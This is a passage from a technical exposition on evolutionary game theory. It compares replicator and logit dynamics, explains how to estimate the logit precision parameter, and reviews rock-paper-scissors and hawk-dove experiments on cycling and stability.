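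Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that in several broad classes of games, including coordination games where both players get the same payoff, a large group approaches the equation's rest points and stays near them for a long but finite time. They also prove that, over an unlimited time, the group spends nearly all of it near the stable rest points. Most laboratory sessions are far too short for rare crossings between equilibria, so the equation is usually a better guide to lab behavior than the unlimited-time analysis.

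### The link to the replicator equation

Near a mixed equilibrium, the logit and replicator equations are closely related. Let z be a small departure from a logit equilibrium x̂ in a game with payoff matrix B, so that payoffs change by Bz. When strategy j's payoff rises, the chance of choosing j changes at a rate of λLⱼ(1 − Lⱼ), and the chance of choosing any other strategy i changes at −λLᵢLⱼ. At rest L equals x̂, so these rates are the entries of λR(x̂), where R is the matrix from the replicator calculation. To a first approximation,

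dz/dt = a[λR(x̂)B − I]z,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves z unchanged. If k is an eigenvalue of R(x̂)B, the logit equation has the eigenvalue a(λk − 1). Hopkins (1999), in *A Note on Best Response Dynamics*, found that as noise vanishes, mixed equilibria have the same stability under noisy best response as under a broad class of evolutionary dynamics.

*Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) extended the comparison to individual learners. It studied stochastic fictitious play, in which each player responds noisily to the average of an opponent's past choices, and reinforcement learning in which players occasionally experiment. The expected motion of each model is a replicator equation with an added disturbance.

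When λ is large, the real part of λk − 1 usually has the same sign as the real part of k, so an experiment that checks only whether a mixed equilibrium attracts play is a weak test between the two equations. If the real part of k lies between zero and 1/λ, the equilibrium repels play under the replicator equation but attracts it under the logit equation. The equations also differ when the real part is exactly zero, as in matching pennies between two groups, where the replicator equation gives closed loops and the logit equation gives inward spirals. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, prove that noisy best response leads to a unique rest point in every two-group game that is zero-sum after rescaling. These games include all those with two strategies per group and a single, mixed equilibrium.

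Abdelraouf and colleagues asked whether memory could help the replicator equation reach an unstable equilibrium. They let players respond to a filtered record of past payoffs as well as to the running total. They proved that no such stable filter makes the equilibrium attract nearby play if R(x*)B has a positive real eigenvalue. In one of their examples, the largest eigenvalue is 1, and the equilibrium at equal thirds repels play under all of these rules. The same equilibrium attracts nearby play under logit choice based on a fading average of past payoffs, whenever the precision λ is below 1. Low enough precision can stabilize some logit equilibrium in any game with smoothly varying payoffs, though that equilibrium may be far from Nash.

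As λ grows, the logit equation approaches the best-response dynamic, not the replicator equation. When λ is large, the motion close to a mixed equilibrium does resemble a sped-up replicator equation, because λR(x̂)B is much larger than I. But the resemblance holds only where payoff gaps are small compared with 1/λ, a region that shrinks as λ grows. Farther away, in hawk-dove, the best-response dynamic raises the hawk share faster when 1 per cent are hawks (0.99a) than when 40 per cent are (0.60a), while the replicator equation raises it ten times more slowly at 1 per cent than at 40 per cent. The two dynamics still often share stable rest points, such as an equilibrium in which everyone would lose by switching.

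### How precise players must be to cycle in Ua

For the rock-paper-scissors game Ua, R(x*)B has the eigenvalues 6 ± 9√3 i. If the logit equilibrium were at x*, the real part of λk − 1 would be 6λ − 1, and play would spiral outwards whenever λ exceeded 1/6, or about 0.167. Cason and colleagues calculate the actual threshold as about 0.18, which is higher because noise moves the rest point. At λ = 0.18 the logit equilibrium is about 21 per cent rock, 29 per cent paper and 50 per cent scissors, and the eigenvalues of R(x̂)B have a real part of about 5.6 instead of 6. At this λ the payoff shocks have a standard deviation of about 7 points, in a game where payoffs range from 0 to 72.

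In S, the game with eigenvalues −6 ± 9√3 i, noise only makes the equilibrium more stable. Cason and colleagues prove that play in S converges to the logit equilibrium from every starting point at every precision.

When λ rises past 0.18 in Ua, the rest point loses its stability and a small limit cycle forms around it. This is a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, which means that groups starting inside or just outside the new cycle spiral towards it. Hommes and Ochea showed that stable cycles can arise this way with only three strategies under the logit dynamic, but not under the replicator dynamic. Numerical work by Cason and colleagues suggests that Ua has exactly one limit cycle at each precision above the threshold, and that the cycle widens as λ rises.

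These predictions assume that people know the state of the whole group and that only a few revise at a time. If each person sees only one opponent before revising, Osawa's results imply that Ua has no cycle at any precision. Very precise players would then settle near equal thirds, because each strategy is the best reply to exactly one other. Revising in large steps can instead produce cycles. In *Bifurcation analysis of the rock–paper–scissors game with discrete-time logit dynamics*, Umezuki (2018) found that a version with separate rounds can approach a closed curve around the equilibrium or a cycle that repeats every three rounds.

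### The Shapley triangle and its time average

In the noiseless limit, the cycle in Ua becomes a triangle with straight sides. The state heads directly for the corner of the currently best strategy until another strategy pays equally well, and then turns towards that strategy's corner. Lloyd Shapley published the first example of learning that fails to converge in this way in 1964, and such a cycle is called a Shapley triangle, or a Shapley polygon if it has more sides. Cason and colleagues give these turning points for Ua:

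| Turning point | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Next heads towards | Time until next turn, in units of 1/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.694 | 0.028 | 0.278 | Paper | 1.49 |
| A₂ | 0.156 | 0.781 | 0.063 | Scissors | 2.17 |
| A₃ | 0.018 | 0.089 | 0.893 | Rock | 1.16 |

The times can be calculated from the equation because the shares of the two strategies that people are leaving shrink in proportion to e^(−at). From A₁ to A₂, the rock share falls from 0.694 to 0.156, which takes ln(0.694/0.156) = 1.49 units of time. A full lap takes about 4.8 units, roughly twice as long as one of the first small cycles that appear at λ = 0.18.

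The average state over a lap is the time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP. Since the state returns to where it started, the average of b(x) − x over a lap is zero, so the average share of each strategy equals the fraction of time the group spends heading towards it. For Ua this gives 1.16/4.82 = 0.24 rock, 0.31 paper and 0.45 scissors, compared with 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 at the Nash equilibrium. The difference is small, so an experiment needs long or repeated observations to detect it.

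Average earnings differ too, at 48 in the Nash equilibrium and about 51.1 on the Shapley triangle, because on the triangle the group spends time in states where ties, worth 60, are common. Under the replicator equation, the group stays near each corner longer than it stayed near the last, and average earnings approach 60. The running average of play never settles, because each stay is long enough to move it towards a different corner.

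### Predictions that differ

The table compares the two equations when players know the current average payoffs and a few players at a time revise their strategies. The hawk-dove figures use λ = 1.

| Setting or measure | Replicator equation | Logit equation |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy that nobody uses | Stays unused | Enters immediately |
| A strictly dominated strategy | Its share falls to zero | Keeps a positive share, which is smaller at higher λ |
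| Switches to a worse-paying strategy | None, if people copy on the basis of average payoffs | Some at every λ, fewer when the payoff gap is larger |
| Growth of a rare, well-paid strategy | Slow at first | Fast at first |
| Doubling all payoffs | Same path, twice as fast | Same as doubling λ, so the path and rest points can change |
| One-group hawk-dove | 66.7 per cent hawks | 61.5 per cent hawks |
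| Two-group hawk-dove | One group all hawks, the other all doves | 99.6 per cent hawks in one group, 4.9 per cent in the other |
| The coordination game, starting with few people on the first strategy | Moves to the second strategy | Moves to the first strategy if λ is below about 3.1 |
| Two-group matching pennies | Closed loops, with a size that depends on the start | Settles |
| Cycles in Ua | Widen towards the edge of the triangle | None below λ ≈ 0.18, then a limit cycle that widens with λ |
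| Average play in Ua over a long time | Never settles | Approaches the TASP at high λ |

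## Setting the parameters from the game and the session

Both equations need payoffs, a matching protocol, a starting state and a speed to produce numerical predictions. The logit equation also needs a precision parameter, and both equations need adjusting if people move in rounds or the group is small. The experimenter chooses some of these quantities, but others depend on the players, so researchers have to estimate them from recorded choices.

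| Quantity | Who determines it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff matrix and matching protocol | Experimenter | Rest points and direction of motion |
| Starting state | Experimenter or players | Which path the group follows |
| Group size | Experimenter | Size of random fluctuations |
| Speed | Players, within limits set by the software | Timing |
| Step size | Both | Whether the group overshoots |
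| Precision λ (logit only) | Players | Rest points, stability and size of cycles |

The only parameter to fit in the replicator equation is its speed, which does not affect the path. A researcher can therefore draw the path before the session and estimate only the timing. The logit equation's revision rate a also affects only timing, but λ changes the path.

The experiment's software can limit how fast subjects change their mixture of strategies. In one treatment run by Cason and colleagues, subjects clicked on a target mixture of rock, paper and scissors, and their actual mixture moved towards it at a fixed rate, taking 10 seconds to go from one corner of the triangle of possible mixtures to another. In another treatment, the mixture jumped to the target within about 50 milliseconds, so the speed depended on how often subjects clicked.

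The matching protocol can also vary by degrees. *Perturbed Best Response Dynamics in a Hawk-Dove Game* (Benndorf and Martinez-Martinez, 2017) analysed sessions in which players earned a weighted average of their payoffs against their own group and against another group. The weight on the other group ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The software chose each player's first action at random. If both actions are equally likely, the initial share of hawks in a group of 12 averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. When two groups later diverge, this chance variation can determine which becomes more hawkish, so a fair test starts the equation from each group's recorded initial share of hawks.

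### Units of payoff and precision

*Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) shows that multiplying every payoff by K leaves the logit equilibria the same if λ is divided by K. Stephenson estimated a noise level of η = 0.599 in a game that paid in dollars per minute, so λ was 1/0.599 = 1.67. The same behaviour gives λ = 0.0167 if payoffs are in cents per minute, and about 100 if they are in dollars per second.

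Estimates from different games can therefore be compared only after multiplying each by a typical payoff difference in its game. The table does this for Stephenson's estimate and two others. Benndorf and Martinez-Martinez obtained λ = 2.51 for hawk-dove when they pooled all their sessions. Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013), in *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, obtained 0.20 for a game that paid 2 points for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The last two columns use the payoff difference that results when a tenth of the group moves away from equilibrium. The move is from paper to rock in rock-paper-scissors, from one target to the other among the opponents in Stephenson's game, and from hawk to dove in single-group hawk-dove.

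| Source | λ | Range of payoffs | λ × range | Payoff gap after the shift | Odds of choosing the best strategy over the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 0.20 | 2 points | 0.4 | 0.3 points | 1.06 to 1 |
| Stephenson, no coordination reward | 1.67 | $5 a minute | 8.3 | $1 a minute | 5.3 to 1 |
| Benndorf and Martinez-Martinez | 2.51 | 15 points | 38 | 0.9 points | 9.6 to 1 |

As published, the hawk-dove estimate is about 13 times the rock-paper-scissors estimate. The ratio is about 94 when each estimate is multiplied by its game's range, and about 38 when each is multiplied by its game's gap. No single scale is correct, but the raw numbers are the worst choice. Rescaling does not bring the estimates closer, and some of the remaining difference probably comes from what the players could see.

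Converting payoffs can change the model when two roles share one λ. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, who introduced logit equilibrium in 1995, converted the payoffs before fitting it to a version of matching pennies that Jack Ochs had run. The row player's 4 and the column player's 1 both became 1.1141, so one of the column player's original points counted for as much as four of the row player's. Fitting a single λ to the original points would have treated the two players differently.

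### Step size in games played in rounds

Many experiments run in rounds, so a large part of the group can move at once. Suppose that in each round a fraction γ of the group revises, and that each of these people moves a fraction θ of the way towards the logit choice. The whole group then moves a fraction s = γθ of the way:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − s)xₜ + sL(xₜ).

The step size s is 0.1 if a tenth of the group switches completely, and also if everyone shifts their mixture by a tenth. The rest points are those of the continuous equation whatever the value of s, but their stability can differ. A small departure z from a rest point x̂ becomes

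zₜ₊₁ = [(1 − s)I + sλR(x̂)B]zₜ,

so an eigenvalue k of R(x̂)B turns into 1 + s(λk − 1). The departure dies out only if all these numbers are less than one in absolute value. In continuous time it is enough that the real part of λk − 1 is negative.

Cason and colleagues worked this out for S, the rock-paper-scissors game with a stable equilibrium, using λ = 0.2 as an illustration. With the eigenvalues at the Nash equilibrium, −6 ± 9√3 i, the formula gives

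1 − 2.2s ± 3.12s i.

The squared absolute value is (1 − 2.2s)² + (3.12s)², or about 1 − 4.4s + 14.56s². This is below one only if s is less than 4.4/14.56, or about 0.30. At that value of s, the state turns by about 70 degrees a round, so it completes a cycle in roughly five rounds.

In S, more precise players must take smaller steps for play to settle. At λ = 0.5 the largest step that works is about 0.10, and if everyone moves the whole way in every round, play settles only when λ is below about 0.06. When everyone moves at once, play can therefore fall into lasting cycles in a game where the continuous equation rules them out. In Ua, the unstable game, the equilibrium repels play at every step size when λ is above about 0.18.

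Copying in rounds has a similar limit. If each round changes the shares by h times the right-hand side of the replicator equation, the eigenvalues are 1 + hk, and S settles only for h below 12/279 = 0.043. At that value a lap takes about eight and a half rounds, so if laps near the equilibrium are faster than that, the group's steps are too large for it to settle.

A cycle in S is therefore weak evidence against either equation if the session ran in rounds. Comparing games is more reliable, because in simulations by Cason and colleagues, play in S stayed closer to the equilibrium than play in Ua at every step size, for both precisions they tried. They expected the smallest steps when mixtures moved slowly in continuous time, larger ones when mixtures could jump, and the largest when everyone chose a pure strategy each round. They developed this theory after collecting the data, so its agreement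 with their results is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

### Random fluctuation in small groups

The step-size calculation still treats the group as infinitely large. If N people choose independently and each picks a strategy with probability p, the share of the group choosing that strategy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). The table shows this standard deviation for three equally likely strategies.

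| People in the group | Possible states | Standard deviation of each share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 91 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 231 | 0.11 |

Halving the fluctuations takes a group four times as large. They remain even when each player faces everyone else. Letting subjects choose mixtures reduces them, because a subject no longer has to commit entirely to rock or to paper.

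Chance alone can make play look unstable. When eight people choose independently at the Nash probabilities of Ua, the squared distance of their play from that equilibrium averages 0.078. The average is 0.187 for the Shapley triangle, the widest cycle that the logit equation allows in this game. A measured distance is informative only when compared with the distance expected by chance. Direction is a better guide to instability, since independent random choices produce as many clockwise as counter-clockwise turns.

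Fluctuations can also sustain a cycle that the equation predicts should die out. Xu and colleagues modelled six people who each choose afresh every round by the logit rule. In their game R(x*)B has eigenvalues ±0.577i, so at λ = 0.20 a departure from equal thirds should shrink to about 12 per cent of its size in one round while turning through a quarter of a lap. Without chance, play would settle almost at once. With six people, each round brings a new random departure, and the response to it shifts the next state slightly in one direction. If the scatter is equal in all directions, the net rotation is roughly λ/(4√3) laps a round. At λ = 0.20 this is 0.029, or one lap in about 35 rounds, which matches the detailed calculation by Xu and colleagues. Group size cancels out of this approximation, so a somewhat larger group would have smaller fluctuations but nearly the same cycle frequency.

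### What players can see

People can follow a revision protocol only if they have the information it uses. Noisy best response requires the current payoff of every strategy. Cason and colleagues showed subjects these payoffs on a "heat map", a triangle coloured by what each possible mixture would earn against the group's current play. Stephenson's subjects saw a line giving the current earnings from each of their two strategies and every mixture of them, but nothing about other people's strategies or payoffs. They could not copy anyone, so only reinforcement could have produced replicator behaviour in that experiment.

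Copying models suit sessions where the screen lists other players' choices and earnings, and reinforcement models suit those where players see only their own payoff. The subjects of Xu and colleagues saw their own choice, their opponent's choice and their own payoff after each round. That is enough information for reinforcement or for copying an opponent who won, but the logit model that Xu and colleagues fitted assumes that everyone knows the state of the whole group. They acknowledge the mismatch and call their model phenomenological, meaning that it describes the pattern but not necessarily how individuals decide. Their low λ may therefore reflect missing information more than careless choice.

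Hiding the information a learning rule needs can exclude that rule, but people may not use the information they are shown. Someone looking at a heat map may still repeat whatever paid well a moment ago. Cason and colleagues asked whether their clear cycles depended on the heat map or on people being able to move at different times.

### Ways of estimating precision

The estimates in the table of precisions come from three methods that use different parts of the data. Xu and colleagues counted the net laps in 12 groups over 300 rounds and chose the λ at which the model cycles at the same frequency. The 95 per cent interval for the observed frequency was 0.009 to 0.048 laps a round, which by the approximation above corresponds to a λ between about 0.06 and 0.33. They also found that groups visited the 28 possible states about as often as the model predicts, but this is a weak check on λ because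 at such low precision the predicted visits are almost the same as under purely random play.

Benndorf and Martinez-Martinez searched a grid of λ values, 0.01 apart, for the one whose rest points came closest to average play in the last 60 of each treatment's 210 seconds. The method does not use the path to the rest point, so it cannot estimate speed. It also needs a game whose rest point moves noticeably with λ. Their separate estimates for the six sessions ran from 0.85 to 3.21, but over that range the predicted hawk share in a single group rises only from about 61 to 65 per cent, a difference of less than one person in a group of 12. Most of the information about λ must therefore come from the treatments in which the two groups split. In the treatments with more weight on a player's own group, the average hawk share was 58.3 per cent, which on its own implies a λ of about 0.44, far below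 the pooled estimate of 2.51.

In the games of Stephenson and of Xu and colleagues, resting states contain no information about the precision λ, because the logit equilibrium is an even split at every value of λ. Stephenson used maximum likelihood on individual switches, choosing the noise level and speed that make the recorded switches most probable given the payoffs at the time. This gave a noise level of 0.599, with a standard error of 0.034, and a speed of 0.674. The method uses the most data and separates how often people revise from how well they choose, but it assumes that they respond to the payoffs the model uses.

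Researchers who have only overall choice frequencies can estimate λ by maximum likelihood in two ways. One finds the logit equilibrium that makes the frequencies most probable. The other calculates each strategy's payoff from the opponents' observed play, treats these payoffs as fixed, and fits logit choices to them. The second is much easier to compute. The two methods agree if the data lie exactly on a logit equilibrium, but Bland and Turocy show that they can otherwise differ widely. For one two-strategy game, the methods gave λ = 1.229 and 1.074. For the last four periods of Ochs's game, the equilibrium method gave an infinite λ and the fixed-payoff method gave zero. Play was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, but both groups of players chose the better-paying strategy less than half the time, so the fixed-payoff method gave no evidence that they were responding to payoffs.

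The fixed-payoff method also has an odd link to the replicator equation. If payoffs do not change, differentiating the logit formula gives

dLᵢ/dλ = Lᵢ(uᵢ − Σⱼ Lⱼuⱼ),

which is the replicator equation with λ in place of time. Someone who starts with equal probabilities and learns by reinforcement for a while therefore ends up with the same choice frequencies as someone who chose by the logit rule from the start. A λ that rises during a session may be measuring accumulated practice.

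In games with several logit equilibria, such as hawk-dove between two groups, the same λ gives more than one prediction. A grid search can also run into numerical problems when λ is large. Bland and Turocy recommend tracing each curve of equilibria continuously instead. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes a simulation method that can handle multiple equilibria and demonstrates it on an asymmetric hawk-dove game (also called chicken).

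### Whether a free λ can fit too much

Logit equilibrium is a special case of quantal response equilibrium, which allows other distributions for the random errors in assessing payoffs. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that for any game, and any choice frequencies in which every strategy appears, some distribution of errors makes those frequencies a quantal response equilibrium. This remains true if the errors for different strategies must be independent, or if each must have the same distribution when taken alone.

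Hawk-dove with 90 per cent hawks illustrates their construction. Dove earns 3.6 and hawk 1.5, so a logit group would move away from this state. But people might assess dove's payoff correctly while overestimating hawk's by 3 with probability 0.9 and underestimating it by 27 with probability 0.1, so that their average error is zero. Hawk would then seem to be worth 4.5 nine times out of ten, so 90 per cent of those who revise would choose it and the share of hawks would not change.

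The logit form is much less flexible. In one-group hawk-dove, changing λ can only move the equilibrium between 50 and 66.7 per cent hawks. With three strategies, the logit equilibria lie on curves inside the triangle and miss most of it. Haile and colleagues accept this, but point out that in some games the curve passes close to most outcomes anyone would have expected. They advise researchers to show every outcome the model could have produced alongside the one that fits best.

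One answer to the objection is to restrict the errors without requiring the logit formula. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey proposed requiring that people choose better-paying strategies more often than worse ones, and choose a strategy more often when its payoff alone rises. The invented errors in the hawk-dove example violate the first requirement. A test by Haile and colleagues relies on even weaker assumptions. They remove a strategy from one player's list, in a game where this does not affect the opponents' play, without changing the distribution of errors for the remaining strategies. The player must then choose each remaining strategy at least as often as before.

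Other predictions hold for every λ, so if the data contradict them, no choice of λ can make the model fit. Benndorf and Martinez-Martinez made two such predictions for hawk-dove, fewer hawks and an incomplete split, and found both effects. They reported their fitted λ values only as an illustration.

A more demanding approach is to estimate λ in one game and apply it to another. Haile and colleagues review mixed evidence on this. One distribution of errors explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs in the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two people each claim a sum of money and the lower claimant gets a bonus. But a formal test in an auction experiment rejected a fixed distribution, and a comparison across several games found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly, apparently because the errors vary with the size of the payoffs. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found that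 even two players in the same game may need different values of λ. Friedman (2019) argues that players think more strategically when their payoffs are more asymmetric than their opponent's.

The dynamic versions are easier to test with recorded paths than with a single set of choice frequencies, because the payoff gaps change as the state moves and one λ has to account for choices at all of them. Stephenson applied one noise level and one speed to all three versions of the attacker-defender game. These settings correctly implied that play would be furthest from equilibrium when the coordination reward was strong, but the predicted average distance was 0.411 and the observed distance was 0.226.

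## Continuous-time experiments on cycles

Early rock-paper-scissors experiments, which ran in rounds, found weak cycles or none. Cason and colleagues used new software that let people change strategy at any time, as in the replicator and logit equations, and compared the results with play in rounds.

### Three games and four ways of moving

The experiment had 11 sessions, run at Purdue University and the University of California, Santa Cruz, with eight people in each. A session had five blocks of five periods, and each period lasted 180 seconds. Players earned the average payoff from facing everyone else in the group. The screen showed the heat map of payoffs, the group's average mixture and its average earnings. It did not show any other individual's choices or earnings, so players could not copy a particular person.

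The groups played the unstable game Ua and the stable game S, both analysed earlier, and a third game, Ub. In Ub, scissors beats rock, rock beats paper and paper beats scissors, so cycles should run the other way. All three games have the same Nash equilibrium, with a quarter of the group playing rock, a quarter paper and half scissors. Players saw the actions labelled A, B and C, so they could not rely on their familiarity with rock-paper-scissors.

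In two treatments people moved in continuous time, and their mixtures either moved gradually to the point they had clicked ("slow") or jumped to it ("instant"). In the other two, each period consisted of 20 rounds of nine seconds, and players chose a mixture each round in one treatment and a single strategy in the other. Groups played Ua and S in all four treatments and Ub only in the slow one. Each of these nine combinations of game and treatment has data from six sessions.

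### Which way play rotated

To measure direction, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the Nash equilibrium to the edge of the triangle, through the states with exactly 25 per cent rock and less than 25 per cent paper. Scissors is common along this line, so in Ua and S rock is the best choice there and its share should be rising. If the rock share rises as play crosses the line, the crossing counts as counter-clockwise, and otherwise as clockwise. The cycle rotation index is

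(counter-clockwise crossings − clockwise crossings) / all crossings.

It equals 1 if every crossing is counter-clockwise, −1 if every crossing is clockwise, and 0 if the two are equally common.

In *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013) found two errors in the program that counted crossings, and Cason and colleagues confirmed them. The program checked whether the midpoint of a step lay below the equilibrium, when it should have checked the point where the step met the line. It also ignored steps that began or ended exactly on the line, each of which should count as half a crossing. The second error matters most when eight people each choose a single strategy, because the rock share is then exactly 25 per cent whenever two of them play rock. If they chose independently at the Nash probabilities, that would happen in 31 per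 cent of rounds.

The table gives the corrected index alongside average play and payoffs. The squared distances from equilibrium leave out the first period of each block.

| Game and way of moving | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff | Squared distance | Rotation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, slow | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.500 | 48.03 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| S, instant | 0.226 | 0.269 | 0.504 | 47.59 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
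| S, rounds with mixtures | 0.242 | 0.294 | 0.464 | 47.95 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| S, rounds with single strategies | 0.247 | 0.320 | 0.433 | 47.57 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Ua, slow | 0.228 | 0.281 | 0.491 | 49.08 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Ua, instant | 0.247 | 0.318 | 0.435 | 49.82 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Ua, rounds with mixtures | 0.225 | 0.342 | 0.433 | 49.70 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Ua, rounds with single strategies | 0.205 | 0.337 | 0.458 | 50.71 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
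| Ub, slow | 0.303 | 0.240 | 0.457 | 48.81 | 0.05 | −0.93 |

Play rotated in the predicted direction in all three games, and almost without exception in the slow treatment of the unstable games. The reversal in Ub is the most convincing part of this result, because players with a general habit of moving from A to B to C would have rotated the same way in every game.

With the line in its original position, the index for S played in rounds is not significantly different from zero, even after the correction. When Wang and colleagues moved the line to start at 23 per cent rock and 26 per cent paper, the index was 0.41 for rounds with mixtures. Starting it at 22 per cent rock and 40 per cent paper gave 0.14 for rounds with single strategies. Both values are significant at the 5 per cent level, and Wang and colleagues conclude that all the treatments have cycles.

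Moving the line is reasonable because noisy players should circle the logit equilibrium, not the Nash equilibrium. But Wang and colleagues found their starting points by scanning the whole triangle, and the significance tests do not account for that search. The point at 40 per cent paper is also some way from average play in that treatment, which was 32 per cent paper. Even with the line starting there, a period averaged 4.1 counter-clockwise crossings and 3.3 clockwise ones, a net gain of less than one lap in 20 rounds, so any cycling in S in this treatment was weak.

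### The size of the cycles in Ua

The replicator equation fits the Ua data badly. Near the equilibrium, it implies that the distance from equilibrium grows about elevenfold per lap, however readily people copy. Groups completed about 8 laps per period in the slow treatment and 31 in the instant one. Play should therefore have reached the edge of the triangle within a few laps and spent most of its time near the corners, where the squared distance is 0.375 for scissors and 0.875 for rock and paper. The observed average squared distances ranged from 0.04 to 0.13. Across the continuous-time treatments of Ua and S, the cycles also shrank rather than widening between the first and last period in 22 of 24 blocks.

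The best-response dynamic also predicts cycles that are too large. Its limit cycle, the Shapley triangle, has an average squared distance of 0.187, and Cason and colleagues found significantly smaller distances in every treatment. The logit dynamic can match the observed sizes with a low precision λ, but this is a lenient test because λ is free and the logit cycle in Ua can be any size from zero up to the Shapley triangle. The distance was larger in Ua than in S for each way of moving, which is a firmer result because this ordering follows from the payoffs without any fitting. The replicator equation also predicts it.

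Cycle frequency does not distinguish replicator from logit dynamics either. Both predict similar frequencies in Ua and S near equilibrium, and Cason and colleagues found no significant difference. The frequency does allow a rough estimate of how often people revised their choices. In the instant treatment of Ua, a cycle took just under six seconds. A logit cycle takes about 2.2 to 4.8 times the average interval between one person's revisions, so people must have revised roughly every one to three seconds.

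### Average play and payoffs

In Ua, average play under the best-response dynamic should approach the TASP, which is about 24 per cent rock, 31 per cent paper and 45 per cent scissors. The prediction for Ub is the same with rock and paper exchanged. Cason and colleagues reject the Nash equilibrium in all five unstable treatments but the TASP in only two, and conclude that the TASP predicts better.

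The slow treatment of Ua is an exception. It had the most regular rotation, yet its average of 23, 28 and 49 per cent is closer to Nash than to the TASP. The logit dynamic can explain this, because a small cycle averages near the logit equilibrium (21, 29 and 50 per cent at λ = 0.18) and only a large cycle averages near the TASP.

An average close to the TASP does not prove that play followed a large cycle, because noisy choice can produce the same departure from Nash without one. In S the best-response dynamic settles at the Nash equilibrium, so there is no Shapley triangle. Yet people who played S in rounds also chose more paper and less scissors than in the Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0.1 the logit equilibrium of S is about 24 per cent rock, 31 per cent paper and 45 per cent scissors, which is almost exactly the TASP of Ua.

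Payoffs in the unstable games were significantly above the Nash value of 48 in all five treatments. They were closer to the TASP value of 51.1 in three treatments and to 48 in the two slow ones. This adds less to the evidence than it might appear to, because payoffs in Ua mostly reflect the distance from equilibrium. Players tie more often away from equilibrium, and a tie pays 60 in Ua but only 36 in S, so moving away from equilibrium raised earnings in Ua and lowered them slightly in S.

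### Cycles in the game that should settle

Cason and colleagues did not expect play in S to keep cycling. Near the equilibrium, each cycle should reduce the distance from it to about 1/11 of its previous value under the replicator equation, and to about 1/100 under the logit equation at λ = 0.2. But groups in the slow treatment completed between eight and nine cycles per period, and even in later periods play stayed about 0.1 from equilibrium (a squared distance of about 0.01).

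Cason and colleagues' explanation is based on step size, and they developed it after collecting the data. In S, the distances rise in the order it implies, from slow to instant to rounds with mixtures to rounds with single strategies. In Ua, instant and rounds with mixtures are in the reverse order.

The account is also least persuasive where the cycles were clearest. At λ = 0.2, S keeps cycling only if a group moves at least 30 per cent of the way to its target in one step. A group of eight seems unlikely to do that when its members click at different times and their mixtures then move slowly across the triangle.

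A delay in responding could have the same effect as a large step. Suppose people react to payoffs as they were τ seconds ago, so that a small departure z from the logit equilibrium follows

dz/dt = a[λR(x̂)B z(t − τ) − z(t)].

At λ = 0.2, with the eigenvalues of R(x̂)B taken at the Nash equilibrium, S stops settling once the delay τ exceeds about a tenth of a lap. That is roughly two seconds in the slow treatment, where a lap took 21 seconds, and one second in the instant treatment. A player who clicks on a corner and waits for the mixture to arrive could easily be that late. Random fluctuations in a small group can also keep a cycle going. These explanations were also made after the fact, and the experiment did not vary players' delay or group size.

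In rounds with single strategies, chance explains most of the distance. Independent random choices would produce a distance of 0.078, compared with observed distances of about 0.09 in S and 0.13 in Ua.

### Speed and rotation across the triangle

Direction and average distance use only a small part of the data, and many dynamics make the same predictions about them. In their 2016 comparison of 15 dynamics, Wang and colleagues used the recorded motion at every part of the triangle. They took 6,300 seconds of play in Ua and 5,400 in S, all from the instant treatment. They then divided the triangle into small patches and calculated the average velocity of the state as it passed through each one. From these velocities they calculated speed and rotation about the Nash equilibrium. They measured rotation as angular momentum, which is larger when the state moves faster, farther from the equilibrium,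 or more nearly at right angles to the line joining it to the equilibrium.

They then computed the same quantities from each equation and fitted the measured values to the predicted ones, allowing one scaling factor. The table gives the R² of each fit. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and a negative value means the scaled predictions did worse than using the average measurement for every patch.

| Dynamic | Rotation in Ua | Speed in Ua | Rotation in S | Speed in S |
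|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Best response | 0.66 | −0.18 | 0.25 | −2.31 |
| Smith | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Logit, noise 1 | 0.68 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −2.03 |
| Logit, noise 10 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Logit, noise 100 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| Projection | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The projection dynamic did best overall in Wang and colleagues' pairwise comparisons. Away from the edges of the triangle its equation is

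dxᵢ/dt = uᵢ(x) − (1/n) Σⱼ uⱼ(x),

where n is the number of strategies. A strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the plain average of all the payoffs. The replicator equation differs in two ways. It weights the average by how many people use each strategy, and it multiplies the result by xᵢ.

In the data, play changed slowly near the equilibrium and faster towards the edges. The dynamics differ in how speed varies with distance from the equilibrium, as two states of Ua on a straight line from the equilibrium towards the scissors corner show. In the first, 15 per cent play rock, 15 per cent paper and 70 per cent scissors. In the second, twice as far from the equilibrium, the shares are 5, 5 and 90 per cent. Between the first state and the second, the speed under the projection dynamic doubles from 10.9 to 21.8, because the payoff differences double. Under the replicator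 equation it falls from 1.96 to 1.47, because few people still play rock or paper. The best-response dynamic is wrong near the equilibrium, where it predicts movement towards a corner at nearly full speed however small the payoff differences are.

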